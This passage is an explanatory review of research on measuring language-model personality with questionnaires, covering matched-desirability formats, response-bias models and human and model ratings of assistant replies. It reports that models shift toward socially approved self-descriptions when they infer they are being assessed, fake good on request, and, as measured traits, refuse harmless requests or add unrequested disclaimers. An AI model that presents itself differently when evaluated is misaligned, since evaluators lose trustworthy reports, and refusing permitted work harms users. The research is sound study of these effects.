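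## Questionnaire experiments with matched desirability

*Socially desirable responding* is the tendency to choose answers that look good over answers that describe the respondent accurately. It is hard to observe directly in people because they remember their first attempt when they retake a questionnaire. With a language model, researchers can open a new session, change one feature of the prompt and compare the answers.

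### Adding more questions to the prompt

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, changed how many questions a model saw at once. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 items and started a new session for each batch. As the batches grew, GPT-4's scores on the five-point scale moved in the approved direction on every trait:

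| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, which would take an average person to about the 88th percentile.

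Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred that they were being assessed. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answers to single questions about as much as showing it five questions at once, so the effect did not require a longer prompt.

The size of the shift differed a lot between models. Going from one question to ten moved Llama 2 by 0.18 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, Llama 3 by 0.98 and GPT-4 by 1.06. Llama 3 moved 0.8 standard deviations further than Llama 2, which a researcher who used only ten-question prompts could mistake for a difference in personality.

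Paraphrasing the items and changing their order made little difference to the shift, but reverse keying reduced it. GPT-4's shift was 1.15 standard deviations when Salecha and colleagues made every item forward-keyed, and 0.54 when they used negations to make every item reverse-keyed. The negated items probably reduced the shift for some reason other than a growing habit of agreement. If that habit had caused about half the shift, as the two figures suggest, the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have fallen between them, but its shift was about 1.2. Salecha and colleagues suggest that negated items occupy a different region of meaning.

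O'Malley (2026) found a similar shift outside personality in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*. Four models answered health questionnaires as a random member of the public, either one item at a time or all at once. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, seeing the whole questionnaire produced significantly healthier answers. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but on the alcohol questionnaire the same model reported more drinking when it saw all the items.

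O'Malley warns that this design can't isolate the effect of awareness of being assessed. A full questionnaire also makes the prompt longer and more clinical, and it surrounds each item with others. The answers to single items aren't an unbiased baseline either. They averaged between 1.9 and 2.3 on the anxiety questionnaire's scale of 0 to 3, so some may have been middling answers given because the model lacked context. GPT-4's single-question scores in the earlier experiment were also mostly close to the middle of the scale. Both experiments show that self-descriptions shift towards socially approved answers, but neither identifies a condition in which the model describes itself accurately.

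### Choosing equally desirable pairs

Okada and colleagues tried to design a questionnaire with no flattering answer. They took 100 statements from a public Big Five questionnaire. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every statement 30 times, in shuffled order, and each statement's desirability score was the average of its 60 ratings. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993.

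Both models also rated 100 adjectives drawn at random from a list with published human ratings, and each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ones. However, this check used single adjectives, while the questionnaire uses statements.

After dropping two statements about voting, Okada and colleagues had a computer search for the best 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair had to concern different traits, no statement could appear twice, and each trait had to appear 12 times. The search made the largest gap in desirability within any pair as small as possible, then reduced the remaining gaps. The largest was 0.18 on the nine-point scale and the average was 0.03. Four of the pairs show the range:

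| Statement | Desirability | Paired with | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
| Get chores done right away (conscientiousness) | 8.07 | Make friends easily (extraversion) | 8.07 |
| Keep in the background (low extraversion) | 4.70 | Do not like poetry (low openness) | 4.63 |
| Get back at others (low agreeableness) | 1.03 | Shirk my duties (low conscientiousness) | 1.03 |

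The pairs are very closely matched in desirability for the two models that rated them, but more loosely for people. The desirability scores of the chosen statements have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the correlation of 0.95 with human ratings also held for statements, a model's rating would typically differ from the human one by about 0.9 points, five times the largest gap within a pair.

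### Turning choices into trait scores

For each pair, the respondent chose a number from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is). Counting these choices would not give usable trait scores. A persona who is extremely tidy and very sociable will prefer the statement about chores to the one about making friends, but so will a persona who is a little untidy and very unsociable, even though the first is higher on both traits. Each choice raises one trait's score and lowers another's by the same amount, so every respondent has the same total. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*. They can be used to rank traits within one respondent but not to compare respondents on a trait.

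Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model that works backwards from the choices:

1. Each respondent has an unknown score, θ, on each of the five traits.
2. Each statement has a *latent utility*, u = a × θ, which represents how well it fits the respondent. Here θ is the score on the statement's trait, and a is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. For reverse-keyed statements, a is negative.
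3. The answer depends on the difference between the two utilities, (u_right − u_left) / √2. A larger difference makes an answer towards the right more likely.
4. The analysis estimates the trait scores and the properties of the statements together, from all the respondents' answers.

They scored ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements with a related model in which each answer depends on one utility instead of the difference between two.

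### Asking models to make a good impression

The experiments used three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each of the nine models answered as 50 invented personas with known Big Five scores. A persona was five sentences of adjectives, one sentence per trait, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to set the trait's level. The adjectives came from the list in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*.

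Every model completed both formats under two instructions. The honest instruction asked it to present itself as it really was, and the fake-good instruction asked it to present itself in the best possible light. For each persona and trait, the shift is:

Δ = θ(fake-good) − θ(honest)

The faking effect for a model on one trait is then:

d = g × (mean of Δ across personas) / (standard deviation of Δ across personas)

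The sign g is −1 for neuroticism and +1 for the other traits, so a positive d always means a shift towards the socially desirable end of the trait. The formula divides by the standard deviation of the shifts, so d depends on how consistent they are as well as how large. An average shift of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a d of 2, and so does an average shift of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. These values are not comparable with the human standard deviations that Salecha and colleagues used.

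With ordinary ratings, all nine models shifted towards socially desirable answers on all five traits. The shifts were much smaller with matched pairs and often close to zero, though some models still moved noticeably. Okada and colleagues treat an average effect of up to 0.2 as negligible and anything above 0.5 as a reason to avoid the format. For most models, the average effect was above 0.5 with ratings but typically below it with matched pairs.

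A format could also resist faking by producing meaningless scores. To rule this out, Okada and colleagues correlated each persona's assigned scores with the scores estimated from the honest answers. The correlations were generally lower with pairs than with ratings, but for most models they stayed at 0.50 or above. They may be lower partly because pairs provide less data, since 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

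### An equal shift on every trait cancels out

If neuroticism is replaced by its opposite, emotional stability, the two statements in every matched pair either both count towards their traits or both count against them, which changes how to read the result. This follows from the matching, because desirable statements describe the approved end of each trait and undesirable ones describe the other end.

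Suppose the fake-good instruction raises a model's score by the same amount, s, on all five traits. For two desirable statements, the difference in utility changes by (a_right − a_left) × s / √2, where a is how strongly each statement reflects its trait. If the two statements reflect their traits equally strongly, the change is zero, and the model's answers stay the same even though it is presenting itself as better on every trait. The smaller shifts with matched pairs therefore show that the format blocks a general move towards approval, not that the models became more honest.

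The same cancellation would hide a real difference between two models if one had more of every desirable trait. It may also explain some of the loss in recovering the personas. Okada and colleagues generated the personas with the correlations found in people, where desirable traits all correlate positively with one another. A single dimension from good to bad accounts for about 45% of the variation in such profiles. If the pairs measured everything perfectly except a persona's average level across the five traits, the estimated scores would correlate only about 0.74 with the assigned ones.

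### Each trait still runs from good to bad

Matching made the two statements in a pair equally desirable, but it did nothing to balance the two ends of a trait. The published desirability scores give these averages for the 60 statements:

| Trait | Statements at the approved end | Statements at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| Extraversion | 7.7 | 3.2 |
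| Emotional stability | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Openness | 7.9 | 3.8 |

Every statement describing low conscientiousness has a desirability score of 2.8 or lower, and every statement describing high conscientiousness scores 7.9 or higher. The questionnaire has no item like "easy-going", which describes low ambition favourably. A choice between doing chores promptly and making friends easily shows which of two favourable descriptions fits a respondent better, but not whether the respondent is careful or bold when both are equally admirable.

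The same format could measure the descriptive contrast, D, if respondents compared cautious with bold and timid with rash. D is half the sum of the two preferences, (c − b) + (t − r). Okada and colleagues did not include such pairs.

The personas have the same limitation. Their adjectives come from a list that describes low conscientiousness with words such as "irresponsible" and "lazy", so a persona low on a trait is also bad at something. A model can answer a matched pair correctly just by remembering which areas of life were described favourably and which unfavourably. If the persona's kindness is described favourably and its work unfavourably, the model should choose "Respect others" over "Complete tasks successfully". The recovery correlations show that models can keep these areas apart instead of relying on a single overall impression of the persona, but not that they can separate what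 a trait word describes from the approval it carries.

### Matching and comparison changed together

Okada and colleagues compared single ratings with matched pairs, which changed two things at once. In the pairs, respondents had to compare statements, and the statements were equally desirable. A third condition with unmatched pairs would separate the effects of these two changes. A model choosing between "Respect others" and "Shirk my duties" could still pick the flattering statement, so any remaining resistance to faking would come from comparison alone.

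*Spotting the "ideal" personality response* (Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues, 2021) measured how far 436 people agreed on the ideal answer for a job applicant. They agreed only slightly when the statements were closely matched in desirability, and noticeably more as the matching got worse. Even in closely matched blocks, the statements' desirability varied by job. Statements matched for "an adult person", as in Okada and colleagues' ratings, may therefore not be equally desirable for an AI assistant.

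*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) tested comparison without matching the options for desirability. GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose one of three strategies for handling emotions or rated each from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation between a character's traits and its strategies had the same direction in both formats. Comparison alone evidently doesn't always change how traits relate to other choices. The experiment can't show whether comparison reduces faking, because it didn't ask the model to look good.

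### Rewriting questions for models

Neutral rewriting, which worked fairly well with people, has had mixed results with models. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested it on political attitudes instead of traits. Three models answered ten survey questions as 5,441 invented Americans with demographic profiles based on those of real respondents. The real respondents' answers provided a benchmark, which trait questionnaires for models usually lack.

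Chapala and colleagues measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much further the models' answers leaned towards the desirable option than people's did. All three models leaned further than people on average, by 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers then reworded the questions to ask what "this respondent" would think, and removed evaluative words such as "good" and "bad" from four of them.

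The rewording brought Llama 8B and GPT-4.1 mini closer to the human answers and took Llama 70B further away. Only the improvement for Llama 8B was consistent enough across questions to suggest it would hold for other questions. Changing only to the third person reduced the gap between model and human answers more reliably for both Llama 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, so the neutral vocabulary may have contributed little. This matters for trait questionnaires because a model that answers in the third person is no longer describing itself.

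Two other remedies did worse. Promising that nobody would judge the answers moved GPT-4.1 mini's answers further from the human ones. Reversing the questions gave unstable results, partly because a reversed question can have a different meaning. For example, one item described a man who works and a woman who looks after the home. Its reversed version described a couple who share both jobs, but someone could approve of both arrangements.

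Chapala and colleagues also found that whenever a question had a desirable answer, it was the more left-leaning one. A model could therefore favour that answer because of a political leaning rather than a tendency to give desirable answers. The opposing answers to such a question are a confounded pair, like "cautious" and "rash", because they differ in both descriptive content and desirability.

### Differences between models' default answers

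An experiment on instructed faking measures how much a model's answers change on request. If a model already describes itself too favourably under the honest instruction, that bias appears in both conditions and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Such a model could seem resistant to faking because it has little room left to improve. Since every model in Okada and colleagues' experiment played the same 50 personas, the results provide little information about how the models differ when they describe themselves.

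Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, examined default self-descriptions by asking six models how closely statements resembled their nature as an AI. The models either rated 120 statements one at a time or ranked them in groups of three. The statements in a group came from different traits and had desirability scores within two points of each other on a ten-point scale, a much looser match than Okada and colleagues achieved.

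The rating and ranking formats gave broadly similar profiles, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness, moderate openness, and low neuroticism and extraversion. But GPT-3.5 Turbo differed clearly from the other models in its ratings and less so in its rankings. At least some of the difference in its ratings may therefore have come from how it used the scale or how favourably it described itself.

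Li and colleagues conclude that ranking captures differences between models better than rating does, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. In each group of three statements, the top one earned +1, the middle one 0 and the bottom one −1, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. When all three statements are desirable, or all three undesirable, the points for the desirable ends of the traits add up to zero. A model can then score high on conscientiousness only by scoring lower on something else. Extraversion scores were much lower in the rankings than in the ratings. Li and colleagues take the lower scores as closer to the models' real characteristics, but they could also mean only that the models more often ranked statements about other traits higher.

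The low extraversion is still informative, because approval alone would not predict it. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports similar default ratings, averaged over 20 runs on a five-point scale:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
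| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 scores 0.8 to 1.6 human standard deviations from the human average in the socially desirable direction on four traits, but almost exactly at the average on extraversion. When Okada and colleagues told GPT-5 to make a good impression, its extraversion score rose too, so the model can treat extraversion as desirable even though its default score is average.

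In the same table, GPT-5 rates itself 0.63 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on conscientiousness and 0.68 points lower on extraversion. General approval can't easily explain this difference, because a model that only described itself more favourably should score higher on both traits. This suggests that default profiles contain some trait-specific content, though the models may not behave differently. GPT-5 may, for example, reject statements about parties and friends because they don't apply to software.

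A model's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could still distort such comparisons. Li and colleagues reverse-scored the reverse-keyed statements and checked whether they gave the same score as forward-keyed statements about the same trait. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of ratings differed by an average of about 4.7 points out of a possible 6 on a seven-point scale. Its score on a trait therefore depended mainly on how many statements of each kind the questionnaire included.

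## Agreement habits that look like trait differences

A questionnaire that holds desirability constant can still produce false differences between models if some tend to answer toward one end of the scale. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B received nearly opposite scores from forward- and reverse-keyed statements about the same trait. A model that tends to agree can look anxious on a questionnaire of anxious statements and relaxed on one of relaxed statements.

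Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested how much of the variation between models comes from this kind of response bias. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open-weight and 10 proprietary) 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait, and compared the answers with existing human data. Five instruments came from the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with human data from 20,993 people. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, using self-report scales and tasks such as choosing between lotteries, with human data from 1,507 people.

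### Separating a trait from a preference for high numbers

Meyer and colleagues model each answer, *x*, as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + β + ε

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, and θ is the respondent's level of the trait on that scale. The keying, *k*, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. The response bias, β, is the amount a respondent adds to every answer regardless of the item's content, and it can be negative. The last term, ε, is noise.

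The test compares each respondent's average answer to the forward items, F, with their average raw answer to the reverse items, R:

1. For forward items, k is +1 and the noise averages out, so F = θ + β.
2. For reverse items, k is −1, so R = 2m − θ + β.
3. A higher θ raises F and lowers R, while a higher β raises both. If θ and β are unrelated across respondents, the covariance of F and R is var(β) − var(θ).
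4. F and R each have a variance of var(θ) + var(β), so their correlation is ρ = [var(β) − var(θ)] / [var(β) + var(θ)].

The correlation is therefore negative when respondents differ more in the trait than in response bias, and positive when they differ more in response bias. Rearranging step 4 shows that response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation.

Here are two invented groups of four respondents, answering on a scale from 1 to 5:

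| F in both groups | Trait group: R | θ | β | Bias group: R | θ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | +1 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | +1 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 |

The forward items alone can't distinguish the groups, because both have the same four averages. Adding the reverse items distinguishes them, because the correlation between F and R is −0.6 in the trait group and +0.6 in the bias group. Response bias accounts for 20% of the variation in the trait group and 80% in the bias group.

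The same two averages give estimates of each respondent's trait and response bias. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the averages, θ = m + (F − R)/2. The response bias estimate is half their sum minus the midpoint, β = (F + R)/2 − m.

In an early check on models, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same calculation. They reverse-scored the reverse items and subtracted their average from that of the forward items, which gives twice β. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In a sample of about a million people, it was close to zero on average, and GPT-4's difference was higher than 89% of people's.

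Estimates of agreement bias depend on scoring reverse items the same way for models and people. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) corrected their earlier study, which had compared unreversed model answers with reversed human answers on 13 items. The correction reduced the estimated agreement bias of gpt-5.4-mini from 1.29 to 0.21 human standard deviations. The model was answering a workplace survey in the role of 100 real employees, so the 0.21 figure doesn't describe its default answers.

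### What 56 models and 20,993 people answered

Meyer and colleagues found opposite signs for models and people on all five traits:

| Trait | Correlation of F and R in models | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models on these traits, and 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Models that agreed more than others with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool".

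Five models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations range from +0.55 to +0.74, which still puts the share due to response bias at about 78 to 87%.

Reverse-keyed items often contain negations, which models handle unreliably, so a model could seem biased because it misread "not". But when Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed items with negations, the five correlations changed by no more than 0.08.

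Larger open models had slightly less bias, but the relationship was weak. Among models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and absolute bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait.

Across the 14 instruments with enough items of both kinds, the proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23 on Meyer and colleagues' index, compared with 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary models' bias was about the same size as the median individual's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The individual figures include the noise in one person's answers, which the average person's score mostly removes, so the comparison with individuals understates how biased the models are relative to people.

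The figure of 81 to 90% therefore describes a panel of mostly open models, half of them with 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. It is not a good estimate for a comparison of two leading proprietary models. The leading proprietary models also had positive but weaker correlations between F and R, and ten models are too few to estimate the share reliably.

### A bias in both directions

A model that agrees with everything has a positive β. Meyer and colleagues found positive values in some models and negative values in others, and each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire. They conclude that sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user, doesn't readily explain the pattern, because it should push all the models towards agreement. However, they tested no base models, so they could not directly measure how much post-training contributed.

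Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found no general habit of agreement. Five models answered questions about legal texts in several wordings. In English, they tended to answer "no" both when asked whether they agreed with a statement and, with one exception, when asked whether they disagreed.

The published counts suggest instead that the models leaned towards rejecting statements, whichever word expressed the rejection. Braun compared "no" answers to "Do you disagree?", which accept the statement, with the number of times a model rejected it in a neutral question. GPT-4o accepted the statement 2,129 times with the neutral question, 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed. The other four models also accepted it less often with both wordings. Some of the drop could instead come from the neutral question, which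 listed the accepting answer first and may have drawn more acceptances from models that prefer the first option.

A preference for one option can also distort tasks in which a model chooses an action instead of rating itself. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favours B will look like a risk-taker. Meyer and colleagues treat the position of the risky option as the task's keying, so a balanced task puts it first in half of the problems. But in one of their tasks, position coincided with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. Someone who takes risks to avoid losses but not to make gains would appear to favour one position on that task.

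In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with a choice between two reasonable actions that express opposite cultural values. An automated check identified which option counted towards the score in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. The order was fixed in the main experiment, so a model that favoured second options would get a higher score.

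The ranking of models in that experiment stayed fairly stable across topics, languages and other conditions, but a constant preference for the second option would be stable too. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that such a preference would add a fixed amount to a model's score. A pilot found no substantial order effects, but its records don't include the number of items, the models or the effect sizes. Didenko and colleagues also could not use Meyer and colleagues' measure of balance, because it requires a scale with a midpoint and items keyed in opposite directions.

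### Why the biased answers looked reliable

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, meaning how strongly the answers to its items correlate after the reverse items are reverse-scored. High consistency can be a sign that the items measure one trait, but response bias can also produce it. The response model gives the size of this effect.

Two items with the same keying have a covariance of var(θ) + var(β). If their keying differs, reverse-scoring changes the sign of the bias in one of them, and the covariance is var(θ) − var(β). In a long questionnaire where a proportion *p* of the items are reverse-keyed, the average covariance is approximately:

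var(θ) + (1 − 2p)² × var(β)

If none of a questionnaire's items are reverse-keyed, all the variation in response bias counts towards consistency. If a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed, a quarter of that variation counts. If half are, none of it counts, so the questionnaire is consistent only if respondents really differ in the trait.

Across the 29 instruments that Meyer and colleagues compared, the correlation between an instrument's proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between its items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. When all or nearly all the items were forward-keyed, the models' answers correlated 0.61 on average. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability with a maximum of 1, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally consider good. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha was as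 low as −0.52 on one task.

The models were more consistent than people on unbalanced instruments and less consistent on balanced ones. Response habits also raise people's reliability somewhat. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* reports that this reliability fell when the researchers controlled for response styles. But people still answered balanced instruments consistently, as we would expect if they differ in the traits.

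The pattern in models did not depend on how Meyer and colleagues asked the questions. They varied whether a model saw the earlier items, whether they used its written answer or the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, and whether they flipped the answer scale. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, and it was nearly the same for models above and below the median size. The researchers tested the proprietary models in only one condition.

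### What the default answers leave open

Meyer and colleagues list several limits of their study, including that they treated each model as a single respondent in its default state, without a persona. This matters because GPT-4o's answers did distinguish between traits when it played 1,250 simulated people. A model can evidently use the items to describe a character, even if response bias explains much of the difference between models' default answers.

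Meyer and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so the open models always gave their most probable answer, even when 3 and 4, for example, were almost equally probable. They think random sampling is unlikely to change such large effects.

Many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a social life. Models may lack stable dispositions, or have ones that these items don't measure. One response is to write new items for models but keep the rating scale, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does. However, better items would not remove any preference a model has for high numbers on that scale.

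The response model also leaves out some habits, including a preference for the midpoint. A language model that answers 3 to every item is scored as having an average trait level and no response bias. Its disposition may be moderate, or it may only tend to give noncommittal answers.

The evidence is better that models really differ in how they judge words. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had 10 open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is. They removed the models' shared judgment of each word and each model's general tendency to rate high or low. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from how particular models rated particular words. These differences were also coherent, because a model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own ratings on the other 13 than from another model's.

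The share was lowest, at 4.8%, for ratings of how pleasant a word is. The models largely agreed on these ratings, which suggests that differences in how favourably they describe themselves come more from how strongly a trait's desirability affects their answers than from disagreement about which traits are good. But rating a word is a different task from describing oneself, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict behaviour.

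### Approval counts as part of the trait

Removing response bias doesn't remove social desirability. Meyer and colleagues considered whether desirability could explain their results, and they write that its influence appears in the trait variance, not the response bias, because it is desirable to be agreeable and low in neuroticism.

A model that favors socially approved answers responds to the neuroticism items as a calm model would, rejecting "I worry about things" and accepting "I keep my cool". F then falls and R rises, which lowers the estimate of neuroticism but leaves the estimate of response bias unchanged. If the preference for approved answers shifts each answer by *e* points, the method estimates neuroticism as θ − *e* and agreeableness as θ + *e*.

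This confounding arises because an item's keying usually correlates with how desirable the item is. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* reports very low desirability ratings for neuroticism items in general, in a Swedish 300-item questionnaire from the same item pool. But excitement-seeking items were rated neutral overall, so some scales related to risk may be less confounded than the Big Five.

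The 10 to 19% of variation between models that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits is therefore still a mixture of description and approval. Models readily flatter themselves in other experiments, but a favourable shift that all models share adds nothing to the variation between them, which may help explain why the figure is not larger. Meyer and colleagues also presented each item in a new chat for these estimates, which avoids the shift that Salecha and colleagues produced by putting more questions in a prompt. The forward–reverse method would record that shift mostly as a change in traits, as it would the shifts that Okada and colleagues produced by telling models to make a good impression.

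Meyer and colleagues suggest another way to detect response bias, which is to reverse the answer labels on half of the items. This would show whether a model prefers one end of the scale without requiring new statements. It would not affect desirability, because agreeing with "I keep my cool" is just as flattering when "agree" is at the other end.

A balanced set of four words can separate all three influences. The forward–reverse method, applied to cautious and rash alone, gives a trait estimate of m + (D + E)/2, which removes the preference for high or low numbers but leaves the descriptive and evaluative contrasts added together. The table below covers the three invented models from earlier, with a midpoint of 4, and a version of Model B that rates every word one point higher. The response bias in the table is the mean of all four ratings minus the midpoint.

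| | Cautious | Timid | Bold | Rash | Trait estimate from cautious and rash | Response bias | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Model C | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B, one point higher | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The forward–reverse method correctly gives both versions of Model B the same trait estimate. But it ranks the three original models as the plain difference between cautious and rash did, with A and C tied and B below them. Using all four words gives each of the three a different combination of D and E, and gives the two versions of B different response biases.

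*Social Desirability Bias*, an online textbook chapter, notes the same advantage of balanced sets, with the extraversion example of *introspective*, *withdrawn*, *communicative* and *chatty*. The separation works only if response bias affects all four words equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls a similar assumption about forward and reverse items improbable for people, partly because reverse items often contain negations. Single adjectives mostly avoid negation, but a model could still inflate its ratings of some words more than others. If it added one point to its ratings of *cautious* and *timid* and nothing to *bold* and *rash*, D would rise by one, and we could not tell from the four ratings alone that a response habit had caused it.

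## Behaviour rated by people and by other models

A questionnaire records only what a model writes about itself. People or other models can instead rate its replies to users, so the ratings don't depend on how favourably the model describes itself. But they can still reflect whether the rater approves of a reply. One rater may call a hesitant reply careful, while another, who wanted more help, calls it timid. *Halo* is the spread of a rater's overall impression into ratings of separate traits. It can make a model that writes pleasing replies look careful, generous and honest.

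### A questionnaire about what assistants do

Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour. To avoid questions that don't apply to software, Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The items covered 12 planned dimensions. 240 were statements that models rated from 1 to 5, and the other 60 were scenarios with four possible replies.

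Contreras took some account of desirability when writing the items. All models tend to deny doing anything "unnecessarily", so the questionnaire describes such behaviour as a difference in threshold, as in "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable". However, the study has no desirability ratings for the finished items.

Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 statements kept 100 of them, in five factors. Raters later judged each factor with a single statement about a model's reply:

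| Factor | Items | What a high score claims | What raters judged in a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | adapts to the user and engages | responded to the user's specific situation |
| Deference | 26 | keeps to the request and withholds judgement | deferred instead of offering its own judgement |
| Guardedness | 16 | refuses ambiguous requests | held back from fully engaging |
| Boldness | 10 | is original, confident and opinionated | took an original approach |
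| Verbosity | 19 | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | gave more information than the user asked for |

Responsiveness drew on 11 of the 12 planned dimensions, and Contreras calls it a broad "good assistant" factor. A general evaluative factor in a questionnaire about assistants would look roughly like this, because ratings of statements on unrelated subjects rise and fall together when the statements all bear on whether the assistant is good.

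A general tendency to disagree with statements could produce the same pattern. Disagreeing with any of the 29 Responsiveness items raises a model's score, even though some of the items nearly contradict each other. For example, a model scores higher if it denies "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and also if it denies that, when it thinks another approach would work better, it follows instructions exactly. All Deference items are also scored by disagreement, while all items on the other three scales are scored by agreement. A model that tends to disagree would therefore score high on Responsiveness and Deference and low on the other three.

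The three strongest correlations between the scale scores have the signs this predicts: 0.43 for Responsiveness with Deference, −0.63 for Responsiveness with Boldness, and −0.64 for Deference with Guardedness. The other seven are weak, at most 0.28 in either direction, so a single habit of rejecting statements can't fully explain the scores.

Guardedness was nearly independent of the other factors, with correlations of at most 0.09. It should have risen with Responsiveness if caution were just another virtue that models claim. Its items also vary in how flattering they are. "I am more concerned with being accurate than with being agreeable" sounds like a strength, while "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse" sounds closer to a fault. A model that accepts both is like a person who admits to being timid as well as cautious.

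This is some evidence that Guardedness has descriptive content, but it comes from the rotated factors. Contreras compared behaviour with the simpler scale scores, on which Guardedness and Deference were far from independent. The scale also has no items for the bold and rash side, so it can't give a descriptive contrast.

### Comparing self-descriptions with replies

To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users, four for each factor. In one, the user asks how many litter boxes two cats need, and in another, the user announces a plan to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. Every model answered each prompt five times, giving 2,500 replies.

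In total, 151 people made 906 ratings of 300 of these replies. Contreras also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. Together they rated all 2,500 replies, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. For each rating, the person or model saw either a forward or a reverse version of the statement, chosen at random. This protects the ratings against raters' tendency to agree with statements, but not against the influence of their approval.

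The table shows how the three kinds of score correlated across the 25 models:

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
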